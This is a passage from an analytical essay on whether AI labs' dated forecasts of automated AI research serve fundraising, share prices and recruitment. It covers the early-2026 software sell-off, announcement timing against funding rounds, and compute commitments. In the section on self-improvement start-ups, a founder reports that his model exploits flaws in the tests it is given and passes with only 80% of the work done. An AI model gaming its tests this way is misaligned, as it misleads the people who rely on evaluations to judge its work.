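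The evidence from share prices is similar for products. Andrews and Farboodi found little unusual movement in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, or in the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia. Differences between companies are easier to see. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, ranked companies by how closely their share prices followed growth in the use of AI. Over the five days around a release by a leading lab, the most exposed companies outperformed the least exposed by 1.7%, or by 0.9% after adjusting for other common influences on returns. The second figure is only weakly significant. They also cite an earlier study by Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, who found a gap of about 5% after the launch of ChatGPT between companies whose work AI could do and those whose work it couldn't.

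All these researchers studied releases of models, which investors can try for themselves, unlike predictions about 2028. The effects on bonds are also worth little to a lab. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields on the debt of financially sound companies fell too, but a company that borrowed $10 billion at a rate 10 basis points lower would save only $10 million a year.

A rise in a lab's own value after it announced a date and nothing else would be better evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares during the period these studies cover, so nobody could look for such a rise. On the morning of Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026, Basu (2026), in *AI's great divergence*, expected the company to be worth more than $1 trillion. Investors were willing to pay a great deal for a company whose leaders predict rapid automation, but they were also buying its existing business.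 Anthropic's daily share price will make a proper test possible. Until then, it is reasonable to assume that the dates themselves bring a financial gain, but nobody has demonstrated it.

### The software sell-off of early 2026

In February 2026 investors repeatedly sold shares in companies that AI might replace, often just after an announcement by Anthropic. On 2 February Anthropic released an add-on for Claude Cowork, its AI agent for office work, that could review contracts and draft non-disclosure agreements. Technology shares lost $285 billion within 24 hours (Kahn, 2026, *Wall Street is convinced AI will kill SaaS*). The falls continued for weeks and became known as the "SaaSpocalypse", after software as a service (SaaS), which customers rent over the internet. On 12 February the S&P 500 dropped 1.57% as traders sold companies exposed to AI, and by then its software sector had fallen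 27% since the previous autumn (Edwards, 2026, *Friday the 13th brings global selloff in stocks and gold*).

The first of these falls followed a product release. *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week* (Zahn, 2026) reported that some investors saw Anthropic's tools as possible replacements for software that businesses already paid for. Fortune (2026) gave the same explanation a few days later, when Anthropic released a new model and OpenAI a new coding assistant. But a tool for checking contracts could not by itself take $285 billion of business from other companies. Investors must have been guessing what Anthropic would be able to automate next, and Anthropic did not have to give them a date.

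The fall in IBM's shares is harder to explain. On 23 February Anthropic published a blog post about using Claude to modernise programs written in COBOL, a 1959 language that many bank systems still use, often on IBM's machines. The post said companies could now do this "in quarters instead of years". IBM's shares fell by more than 13%, their biggest one-day drop since October 2000. *IBM gets a taste of the Anthropic treatment* (Oreskovic, 2026) pointed out that IBM had long sold tools for the same job, including AI ones. Anthropic's claim was about what customers could already do, and its post gave no date for any future ability.

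Investors had also been reading "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", which a small firm called Citrini Research published on the Sunday. It imagined AI agents replacing office workers and setting off a financial crisis. The Dow Jones index fell by more than 800 points on the Monday. DePorre (2026) called the scenario the main reason, but noted that Citrini had clearly said it was not a prediction. Small (2026), in *The Dow Dropped 800 Points*, listed IBM among the stocks that fell, along with three software companies that each lost more than 9%. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) was more cautious, suggesting that this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

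A small event study in *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) helps separate the two causes. It uses seven large software and infrastructure companies as a comparison group for eight companies that maintain or modernise old software, including IBM, and for 16 banks, insurers and payment companies. Over the three trading days from 23 to 25 February, the first group did about 6.4% worse than the comparison group and the financial companies did about 2.6% worse. Almost all of this happened on the Monday, when the gaps were about 5.5% and 2.9% (calculated by subtracting the paper's figures for the last two days from the three-day totals).

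The financial companies' fall fits Citrini's story of a financial crisis better than it fits Anthropic's COBOL post, because cheaper modernisation would save those companies money. The much larger fall among companies that sell modernisation services suggests that the post mattered too. The sample is small, though, and companies that mentioned old software more often in their official filings did not fall significantly further.

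Citrini's scenario suggests that a vivid, dated story can move prices even when it contains no new facts about AI. Not all professional investors found it convincing. Within days, the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal that, according to *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026), accused Citrini of ignoring basic economics. No lab received money directly from any of this. A fall in IBM's shares benefits Anthropic only if Anthropic's own investors conclude that it will win IBM's customers.

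Private investors may respond more directly to announced dates, since some have funded start-ups whose main aim is to automate AI research. But those investors may be backing the goal or the founders, regardless of the date.

### What draws researchers to a lab

Meta's hiring drive in 2025 combined heavy spending with a bold claim about the future. In June it agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to help lead a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. In a memo on 30 June, Zuckerberg told staff that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was "coming into sight", and named 11 people who had joined from rivals or were about to. In a public letter a month later, he said that the rest of the decade was likely to be decisive. He gave no date for an automated AI researcher in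 either document.

Sam Altman said on a podcast that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, responded in a staff meeting that only a few senior people were getting offers that large. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million over four years from Meta, then accepted about $250 million. Meta's view of the future presumably hadn't changed between the two offers, so money seems to have made the difference. But Zuckerberg met Deitke in between and may have persuaded him in other ways.

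Researchers also want computing power. Zuckerberg told The Information that recruits were asking to manage as few people as possible and to have as many GPUs (the chips used to train AI) as possible. An early automation date can therefore attract staff indirectly. If it persuades investors to pay for more chips, the lab becomes a better place to work, even for researchers who don't believe the date.

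High pay offers did not always attract recruits. In July 2025 Wired reported that Meta had approached more than a dozen people at Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, and that none had accepted, although one offer was worth more than $1 billion over several years. Meta disputed parts of the report, and Andrew Tulloch, one of the start-up's founders, moved to Meta that October. Thinking Machines had launched with a promise to build AI that works with people, instead of concentrating on fully autonomous systems, so its staff probably did not stay because of an early date for automation.

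Figures on staff turnover are broader but no easier to interpret. SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks careers, reported in 2025 that about 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Anthropic's leaders predict rapid automation, but OpenAI has also announced ambitious goals. The companies differ in their reputation for safety, how they treat staff and how quickly their shares have gained value, any of which could explain the gap.

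Short timelines could still affect who applies. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI research programme at Cambridge, told the news agency AFP that people who are very optimistic about current methods are probably more likely to join the companies pursuing them (Barfield, 2025, *Startups and academics clash*). This is the selection effect again, but he offered it as a suggestion, without a survey to support it. Short timelines can also drive people away. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

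A researcher who expects AI to be doing most research by 2028 has an extra reason to care about pay, since on that view the next two years may be the last in which a human researcher can command such a salary. Belief in the date and desire for money would then both favor accepting an offer, so accepting one would not show which had mattered more.

Meta's drive shows that money and computing power can attract researchers, though not all of them. It is only an assumption that predicting an early date for automation also attracts them. Testing this would require asking researchers with several offers how much each lab's timeline influenced their choice, or comparing applications before and after an announcement. Lab leaders may well believe that bold statements help. Emails from OpenAI's early years, later disclosed in court, show its founders considering how their public stance would affect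 recruitment.

### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims and turns the promises into threats. Vinsel's main targets were academics and journalists, but the word now also covers companies that describe their own technology as dangerous. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) defines it as exaggerated self-criticism that promotes the power of a technology.

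Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes the most careful version of the charge that warnings about AI work as marketing. Serazio, a professor of communication, was responding to Coxon's resignation, and in particular to Coxon's statement that the warnings were not a marketing stunt.

- AI companies have spent so much that they can make it back only if people adopt AI in almost every part of their lives.
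- People will do this only if they think the technology is extraordinarily powerful.
- Nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could wipe out humanity, and one that can do that can surely answer your emails.
- A warning of extinction therefore helps to sell AI, whether or not the speaker intends it to.

Serazio accepts that the risks may be real and that the people warning about them may be sincere, so evidence of their sincerity does not rebut his charge. The charge depends on whether warnings make people more willing to buy AI products or invest in AI companies, and Serazio offers no measurements of this. His own research gives some reason to doubt it. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment, with AI organising book clubs and helping to write children's fan letters. In their paid advertising, companies seem to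 think that usefulness sells better than fear.

Other critics think companies benefit in different ways. Kristian Kersting, a German AI researcher whom Barfield quotes, thinks they use talk of danger to present themselves as the only people who can be trusted with the technology, which makes everyone else depend on them. Jones argues that warnings distract from harms AI is already doing, such as copyright infringement, and complains that journalists repeat round-number estimates of the chance of extinction without asking for evidence. He also said in October 2026 that there was no evidence of recursive self-improvement. That was already doubtful, and a week later METR concluded in a published assessment that AI models at Anthropic were advancing at nearly twice their historical pace, largely because of AI itself. Basu adds that, by Anthropic's own figures, the share of its research tasks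 led by Claude rose from under 1% in February to over 25% in August, though people still supervised the work.

The journalist Garrison Lovely gave the main reply in December 2024, arguing that if talk of extinction were good for business, the heads of the biggest technology companies should promote it most. He collected their statements and found that, of the people then running those companies, only Musk had explicitly called AI a threat to human existence. Zuckerberg had called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called the idea overhyped, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had compared AI to a microwave oven. According to a book by the reporter Cade Metz, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 hoping to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he was worried about what lawmakers would think. In 2024, Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed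 a California AI safety bill that took such risks seriously.

Lovely also noted that Altman had described superhuman AI as probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in February 2015, months before OpenAI was founded. Altman had no AI products to sell then. He could have been building interest in a future company, but some researchers and philosophers already shared this fear, so the industry did not invent it.

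This is strong evidence against an industry-wide conspiracy. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders did issue warnings and whose needs differ from those of Amazon or Meta. In 2024 an established, highly profitable company had little need to convince anyone that it mattered, while a young lab had to persuade investors to fund it for years before it made a profit. Lovely's evidence also concerns warnings of catastrophe, and a lab could be sincere about those and still skew its predicted date for an automated coder to suit its interests.

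On 14 September 2026, after AI executives had called for slower development, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by 147 points, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). Free Press Journal's *AI Stocks Tumble In Asian Markets* reported falls for chipmakers and for SoftBank, a Japanese group that has invested heavily in OpenAI. The executives' warnings did not work as advertising to these shareholders that day. But a slowdown would reduce chip sales however powerful people believe AI to be, so the fall doesn't show that investors dislike hearing about AI's power.

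### How the public responds

Alarming claims attract coverage. Coxon's resignation post spread widely online and made headlines, and Jones complains that AI companies get far more press coverage for free than other businesses could buy. But coverage only helps a company if it changes what people think or do in the company's favour.

Polls suggest that years of publicity have not made AI popular. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. More than a year later, Serazio still called it a deeply unpopular technology. Jones cites the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, which found that 89% of the public support regulation. Basu blames part of the hostility on AI leaders, whose swings between promising utopia and warning of mass unemployment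 have, she says, "poisoned public trust" and fed opposition to data centres. That is a reporter's judgement, and people may dislike AI for other reasons, such as higher electricity bills or bad experiences with chatbots. People who dislike AI may also keep paying for it.

In an experimental study, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophic risks made readers more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This counts against Jones's claim that the warnings distract people, at least for those who read a few headlines in a survey.

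Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested the effect of dates by giving 2,440 American adults different accounts of when AI would transform the economy. Some read that it would happen in 2026, some in 2030 and some in 2060. The earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about their jobs, but had little effect on when they expected jobs to disappear or how strongly they supported policies such as retraining. Investors and officials may look more closely at a date than survey respondents do. But if most people respond similarly to 2026 and 2060, a company that wants to impress the general public gains little by choosing the earlier year.

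## Announcement dates compared with fundraising and infrastructure deals

When an AI company makes a bold claim in the same week that it raises money, critics often suspect that it made the claim for investors' benefit. OpenAI announced research goals in October 2025 and Anthropic published an essay in June 2026, both within days of major financial news. This timing is weaker evidence of a motive if the two companies had such news often.

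### OpenAI on 28 October 2025

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its structure limited how it could raise money. On 28 October 2025 it finished converting its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, which the nonprofit still controls. Fortune (2025) reported that the deal lifted these limits and gave Microsoft, an early investor, a 27% stake worth about $135 billion. The deal also removed a major obstacle to selling shares to the public, according to Semafor's *OpenAI completes restructure as for-profit company* (2025). The nonprofit also stands to gain from investors' optimism, because it will receive a larger share of the company if the valuation reaches a set milestone, according to *Built to benefit everyone* by Bret Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board.

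Altman and Pachocki gave their dates for an AI research intern and an automated AI researcher in a livestream the same day. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reported Altman's summary on X, in which he warned that "we may totally fail at this goal" but said OpenAI was announcing it anyway because the possible effects were so large. In the same summary, he put the company's compute commitments at about 30 gigawatts, roughly the output of 30 large nuclear reactors, with a total cost of about $1.4 trillion.

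Altman's warning that OpenAI might completely fail to meet its March 2028 research goal is evidence against the simplest suspicion, that the company named the date to convince investors their money was safe. Someone with that aim would not usually volunteer such a warning. But the warning applied only to the research goal. Altman still gave investors a confident view of the general trend, writing that OpenAI was comfortable with the spending because of the growth it foresaw in its models' abilities and its revenue.

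The timing of OpenAI's restructuring depended partly on almost a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, but the company could choose when to announce its research goals. It announced them on a day when investors and reporters were paying unusual attention. However, the hour-long session also covered erotica on ChatGPT, the retirement of older models and the threat to jobs, according to The Information.

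OpenAI may also have had an innocent reason to announce the goals and the spending together. It planned to run its automated researchers on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, so some of the money was for that research. The timing shows that OpenAI used the dates to help make its case for capital, but not that it would have named later dates without the spending announcement. Finding the same dates in an internal plan from several months earlier would suggest that it would not have named later ones.

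### Anthropic on 4 June 2026

Anthropic made two financial announcements in the week before it published its essay. On 28 May 2026 it announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. On 1 June it said it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the registration document that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. It published the essay on 4 June.

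In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argued that AI was already speeding up the company's work and might eventually design its own successors. They cited public benchmarks and previously unreleased internal figures, and qualified most of the striking ones.

| Evidence | Anthropic's own qualification |
|---|---|
| Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic was merging in May 2026, and a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024 | Lines of code measure quantity, so "eight times" almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity |
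| Claude made a small training program run about 52 times faster, against about 3 times a year earlier | The multiple depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and real training did not speed up by that much |
| AI agents closed 97% of a performance gap in a safety research problem, against 23% for two human researchers | People chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models |
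| At 129 points where a researcher had taken a detour, Claude proposed a better next step 64% of the time | Where the researcher had chosen well, models did better only about 20% of the time |

A company that cared only about impressing investors could have left these qualifications out, although two of them appear only in footnotes.

The essay also gives no date for recursive self-improvement. Its history of work at Anthropic ends with a stage labelled "20XX?", and Favaro and Clark wrote only that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. The essay leaves out the 60% estimate that Clark, Anthropic's co-founder, had published a month earlier. That omission is surprising if Anthropic wanted to create excitement about its shares, because the estimate was his most quotable number. US restrictions on what companies may say before a share offering may explain it. Clark's colleagues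 may also not have shared his estimate.

The day after the essay appeared, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that some observers wondered whether Anthropic was stirring up hype before its stock market debut. Nolan also pointed out that Anthropic was now recommending that labs be able to pause together, but in February had dropped its own pledge never to train a model without guaranteeing adequate safeguards in advance. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had earlier accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda", which the company denies.

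Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quoted Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who said the big AI companies were all joining a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement. It also quoted Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, who doubted that the call for a slowdown was genuine and thought the coding figures showed a helpful tool instead of "a great leap". Anthropic did not answer the magazine's questions about whether it had overstated its systems' abilities. METR's October assessment of Anthropic's progress favours the company on that point.

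Anthropic said it published the essay because governments and the public needed time to prepare and should have a say in what happens. It promised to bring policymakers, researchers and rival companies together to discuss the subject. It had also promised in May, before submitting the draft S-1, to publish more about AI speeding up AI development, so the filing probably didn't prompt the essay, though Anthropic must have been preparing for the share sale at the same time.

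The essay could not have helped to raise the $65 billion, because investors had already agreed to provide it. It could still influence buyers in the initial public offering (IPO), the company's first sale of shares to the public, but Anthropic did not set a price for those shares until 18 November, 167 days later. By then investors had newer models and detailed accounts to judge. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reports that the shares were priced at $83 each, above the expected range of $70–78, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Investors were clearly enthusiastic, but nobody can tell how much of that enthusiasm, if any, came from the June essay.

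Lang and Lundholm found that companies tended to increase their disclosures most before offerings in which existing shareholders were selling. In Anthropic's offering, existing shareholders sold only about 24 million of the 1,127 million shares, or 2%, according to figures that Anthropic (2026) published when the sale closed. They still had reason to want a high price, because it increased the value of the shares they kept.

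### How often a claim falls near a financing event by chance

A claim's timing near a financing event is suspicious only if such timing is unusual. The table below lists OpenAI's and Anthropic's main funding rounds since January 2025, their steps towards going public, and OpenAI's restructuring. For the more recent OpenAI entries, the $852 billion valuation comes from ABC News' *OpenAI, company behind ChatGPT, files for IPO* (2026), the filing from The Straits Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI files for IPO after Anthropic* (2026), and the November round from Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026).

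| Date | Company | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2025 | Anthropic | Raises $3.5 billion |
| 31 March 2025 | OpenAI | Announces a round of up to $40 billion |
| 2 September 2025 | Anthropic | Raises $13 billion |
| 28 October 2025 | OpenAI | Completes its restructuring |
| 12 February 2026 | Anthropic | Raises $30 billion |
| 27 February 2026 | OpenAI | Announces $110 billion of investment |
| 31 March 2026 | OpenAI | Closes that round at a valuation of $852 billion |
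| 28 May 2026 | Anthropic | Raises $65 billion |
| 1 June 2026 | Anthropic | Submits a draft S-1 confidentially |
| 8 June 2026 | OpenAI | Files confidentially for an IPO |
| 26 October 2026 | Anthropic | Files its S-1 publicly |
| 6 November 2026 | OpenAI | Reportedly raises $11 billion |
| 18 November 2026 | Anthropic | Prices its IPO |

The period from 1 January 2025 to 5 December 2026 has 704 days. To find the share of days on which an announcement would look suspicious, we count each day within 30 days of at least one event and divide by 704. The result is 336 days (48%) for OpenAI and 319 days (45%) for Anthropic.

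| | Days within 30 days of an event | Days within 7 days of an event |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 48% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 45% | 13% |
| Either company | 64% | 24% |

If OpenAI had made a claim about automation on a random day, the claim would have had almost an even chance of falling within a month of the company's financing news. If each of the two companies had made one claim on a random day, there would have been a 71% chance that at least one claim looked suspiciously close to its company's financing news.

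These percentages are too low because the list leaves out loans, employee share sales and many supplier deals. Adding two infrastructure announcements, the Stargate data-centre project of January 2025 and a partnership with Nvidia that September, raises OpenAI's percentage from 48% to 60%.

OpenAI's disputed announcement came on the same day as a financing event and Anthropic's came three days after one, both well within 30 days. A claim made on a random day had only a 13% chance of falling within a week of such an event. But critics picked out these announcements partly because of their timing. If a company makes ten claims on random days over this period, the chance that at least one falls within a week of a financing event is about 75%. Executives at both companies talk about the future of AI far more than ten times in that time.

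Starting from the claims and then looking up the financing dates is fairer. Of five prominent claims by the two companies, four fell within 30 days of one of the company's own financing dates: Amodei's coding forecast of March 2025, OpenAI's goals of October 2025, Clark's forecast of May 2026 and the essay that June. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement about its research-intern goal did not. If the timing were random, at least four of the five would fall that close about 14% of the time, so this is only weak evidence of a pattern. The evidence is weaker still because Clark's forecast and the essay were close to the same funding round.

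A complete list of dated claims would allow a better test, but even a clear pattern would have more than one explanation. A lab that has just built a much better model has good reason to raise money, and its leaders have good reason to predict earlier automation. Claims and funding rounds would then cluster even if neither influenced the other.

### Start-ups that sell the goal itself

OpenAI and Anthropic have large existing businesses, so their funding is weak evidence of what investors will pay for the prospect of automated research. Some start-ups offer investors almost nothing besides that prospect. Huxiu's *半年砸进200亿元，顶级资本正在疯狂下注* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, counted more than $3 billion invested in companies working on recursive self-improvement in the six months to October 2026, and more than $5 billion since the start of the year. None of these companies had yet got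 AI to improve its successors without human help.

| Start-up | Founders | Money raised | What it had to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive Superintelligence | Richard Socher, Yuandong Tian and six others | $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion, May 2026 | No results that outsiders could verify by October |
| Mirendil | Two former Anthropic researchers | $200 million at a valuation of $1 billion, June 2026 | A plan to sell self-improving AI research to other companies |
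| Chaoyan Intelligence | Chen Yongchao of Tsinghua University | Almost 400 million yuan (about $55 million) by September 2026 | A first model, released that October |
| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, and colleagues | $1.2 billion, December 2026 | A staff of 43 and a plan to speed up science with AI |

Dina (2026) reports in *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI* that Mirendil's founders had left Anthropic after barely a year. Huxiu reported that, within three months of that first round, the company was discussing another at a $5 billion valuation. The figures for Discovery Loop come from a Financial Times story summarised on AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups* page.

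The term "recursive self-improvement" may help companies raise money. 陈 (2026), in *95后清华助理教授让AI自我进化，不到半年融资4亿*, interviewed Chaoyan's founder and found no agreement in the industry on what the term covers. Some people reserve it for AI that trains its own successor, while others apply it to any AI that helps to write code and run experiments. A third group thinks it is an old idea, continual learning, under a name that is easier to sell to investors. The founder said that his own model exploits flaws in the tests it is given and can pass with only 80% of the work done.

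Investors can value these companies highly without expecting them to succeed soon, or at all. Suppose a working system would make Recursive Superintelligence worth $500 billion. A valuation of $4.65 billion then makes sense if the chance of building one is about 1%, ignoring the time value of money and the chance of a partial success.

The start-ups' funding shows that investors will back companies trying to automate AI research well before anyone achieves it, but it does not show that naming an earlier date would have raised their valuations. The start-ups also give the large labs a new reason to announce similar goals, since many of the founders came from those labs and compete with them for researchers and investors.

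### What the data centres have to earn

A compute commitment gives a lab a motive that lasts much longer than the one a funding round creates. In a January 2026 letter to Altman, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) compared OpenAI's commitments with its income, using press reports and the company's own projections. The commitments total $1.4 trillion over eight years, or an average of $175 billion a year. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025. The company expected revenue of $30 billion in 2026, $60 billion in 2027, $100 billion in 2028 and $200 billion in 2030, and did not expect to make a profit until 2030.

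Warren assumed revenue of $100 billion in 2028 and $200 billion in each of the next five years, for a total of $1.1 trillion, which is $300 billion less than OpenAI's $1.4 trillion in commitments. Adding revenue for 2026 and 2027, which she left out, and lowering 2029 to $150 billion brings the total to $1.14 trillion and the gap to $260 billion. The real gap would be wider, since OpenAI also has to pay its staff and cover other costs. If revenue stopped growing at $100 billion in 2028, the total for 2026 through 2033 would be $690 billion, less than half of the commitments.

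The $1.4 trillion was not all firm debt. Altman described it as the total cost of owning the capacity over time, and Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* put OpenAI's signed agreements at $1.1 trillion. Companies can also renegotiate contracts or delay construction.

To earn this money, OpenAI needs its revenue to grow very fast, but that growth does not have to come from an automated AI researcher. Altman expected hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue by 2030 from consumer devices, robotics and AI-powered scientific discovery, Malay Mail (2025) reported. Of these, only scientific discovery is close to automated research. He also said that a shortage of computing power was already forcing OpenAI to limit its products, and The Decoder's *Sam Altman says scaling up compute is the "literal key"* reported his view that more computing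 power would directly increase revenue. If he is right, ordinary customers could pay for much of the capacity. Advertising could also help, although an analyst whom Warren cites expected it to bring in only $25 billion a year by 2030.

Still, March 2028 is a convenient date for OpenAI's finances. An automated researcher built by then could help produce the growth the company projected for 2028 to 2030, while one built in 2035 would arrive after most of the company's bills were due. OpenAI therefore has as much reason to try hard to meet the date as it has to want people to believe it.

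OpenAI has to keep raising money until its revenue covers its spending. Investors have been willing to provide it so far, and the company's valuation rose from $500 billion in late 2025 to $1.25 trillion a year later. OpenAI has a reason to sound optimistic because it needs investors' confidence, but good news about ChatGPT subscriptions would also reassure them and would be easier to check than a research goal for 2028.

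### The dispute over a government backstop

OpenAI's financing became a political issue in November 2025. On 5 November its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said at a Wall Street Journal event that the government could provide a "backstop" to help pay for data-centre chips. Under such a guarantee, taxpayers repay lenders if the borrower cannot. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she answered "Exactly". Friar said the guarantee would make loans cheaper and let companies borrow more against the same assets, and called AI "almost a national strategic asset".

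Friar withdrew the idea after public criticism (SpaceDaily, *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea*, 2025). The next day Altman wrote that OpenAI did not "have or want" government guarantees for its data centres and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions (Bloomberg, *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI*, 2025).

Warren was not satisfied, because on 27 October, the day before the livestream, OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. It had also suggested grants, loans and loan guarantees for American manufacturers, including makers of electricity grid equipment. OpenAI would have benefited from both proposals, though they don't strictly contradict Altman, who was talking about guarantees for OpenAI's own data centres. In an earlier letter on the Senate Banking Committee's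 website, Warren had suggested that the company might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the wider economy so that officials would have no choice but to support it.

Friar's remark suggests that lenders had doubts, or at least wanted to charge for the risk. It doesn't show that OpenAI doubted its own plans, because even a borrower that is certain it can repay prefers a lower interest rate. On $100 billion of debt, a rate three percentage points lower would save $3 billion a year. SpaceDaily reported that Friar's concern was how long data-centre equipment would stay useful, which is a problem even if AI progresses as fast as OpenAI hopes.

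However, a government guarantee would make borrowing much weaker evidence of anyone's beliefs about AI. A bank that will lose its money if AI disappoints has to estimate how likely that is. If taxpayers would cover the loss, the bank can lend without judging whether OpenAI will build an automated researcher in 2028 or at all.

The dispute also shows how easy it is to find suspicious timing. On the day Altman denied wanting guarantees, OpenAI published *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), a post about how AI was producing new knowledge and abilities. The date alone would not support a critic's claim that OpenAI published the post to distract people from the dispute or to impress nervous lenders.

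### Spending as evidence of belief

The commitments that give companies a motive to exaggerate can also be a reason to believe them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, treats investment as an implicit forecast. On this reading, today's spending is a very costly signal of what companies expect. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were together spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure. By comparison, Cyc, a database of common-sense knowledge that was the most ambitious project of the 1980s AI boom, received about $500 million over a decade.

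Sarma and colleagues also give reasons for caution. The biggest investors are often the companies that make the boldest forecasts, so the forecasts and the spending reinforce each other and are not independent evidence. A handful of very rich technology companies may also have few other places to invest so much money. And a company may build data centres because it fears what will happen if a rival gets there first, even if it doesn't think automation is likely.

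A hypothetical example shows how much this fear matters. A lab can spend $100 billion on computers. If automated research arrives by 2028, the computers will be worth $1 trillion to the lab, because without them it would lose the business to a rival. If automated research doesn't arrive by then, the computers will be worthless.

- If the lab bears the whole cost, spending the money makes sense whenever the chance of automation by 2028 is above 10%.
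- If the lab could earn back half the cost by using the computers for chatbots instead, a chance above about 5% is enough.
- If the computers are worthless without automation but lenders would absorb $80 billion of the loss, a chance above about 2% is enough.

The spending would therefore be consistent with thinking automation by 2028 is probable, but also with thinking it is very unlikely. Malay Mail reported that Altman justified building so much by arguing that having too little computing power is a bigger risk than having too much. Someone could accept this argument without expecting OpenAI to meet its 2028 goal.

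OpenAI's financing comes closest to the third case. Warren cites a Financial Times estimate that its partners had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centres for it, leaving OpenAI with comparatively little debt of its own. Under a separate deal, Nvidia was to invest $100 billion in OpenAI in stages as OpenAI bought at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems, so much of the money would return to Nvidia as sales. Selling shares encourages long shots less than borrowing does, because shareholders take part in any success while lenders get back only what they are owed.

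When Anthropic went public, seven companies, including Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom, bought about $26 billion of its shares at $83 each, the same price the public paid. They could lose money if the shares fall, but several of them sell chips or computing capacity to AI companies and can profit from Anthropic's spending even if automated research takes much longer than its leaders predict.

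In July 2026, Recursive Superintelligence put $410 million, almost two-thirds of what it had raised, into a single multi-year contract with Amazon's cloud business, and said it would never sign a smaller one (Dina (2026), in *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal*). The contract is good evidence that its founders mean to pursue automated research, because the company has no large chatbot business that could use the computers if that research proves harder than it hopes. It is weaker evidence of when they expect to succeed, because most of the money came from investors and any AI start-up that wants to compete has to buy computing power.

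## What pitch decks, contracts, court exhibits and share-offering filings show

Public statements reach both investors and regulators, so they seldom reveal what a company would tell either group alone. Documents written for one audience can reveal this, and leaks and lawsuits have made several of them public. US law also requires a company that sells shares to the public to publish a long account of itself, in which errors can be expensive.

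Leaks and court exhibits are a biased sample. In the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI, each side released emails that made the other look bad. A founder's old email with a cautious forecast would have helped neither side, so neither had much reason to release it.

### Anthropic's 2023 pitch to investors

In April 2023 the news site TechCrunch reported on a pitch deck that Anthropic was using to seek as much as $5 billion from investors over two years. The company expected to spend $1 billion within 18 months on a model, Claude-Next, that would be ten times as capable as the most powerful AI of the day. It told investors that such models could "begin to automate large portions of the economy", and predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

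That prediction gave investors a reason to hurry, because anyone who accepted it had to back a leading lab before 2025 or miss the chance. The deck therefore shows that Anthropic used a forecast with a specific date to raise money, which the timing of announcements can only suggest. It doesn't show that Anthropic disbelieved the forecast or moved its date earlier to suit the funding round.

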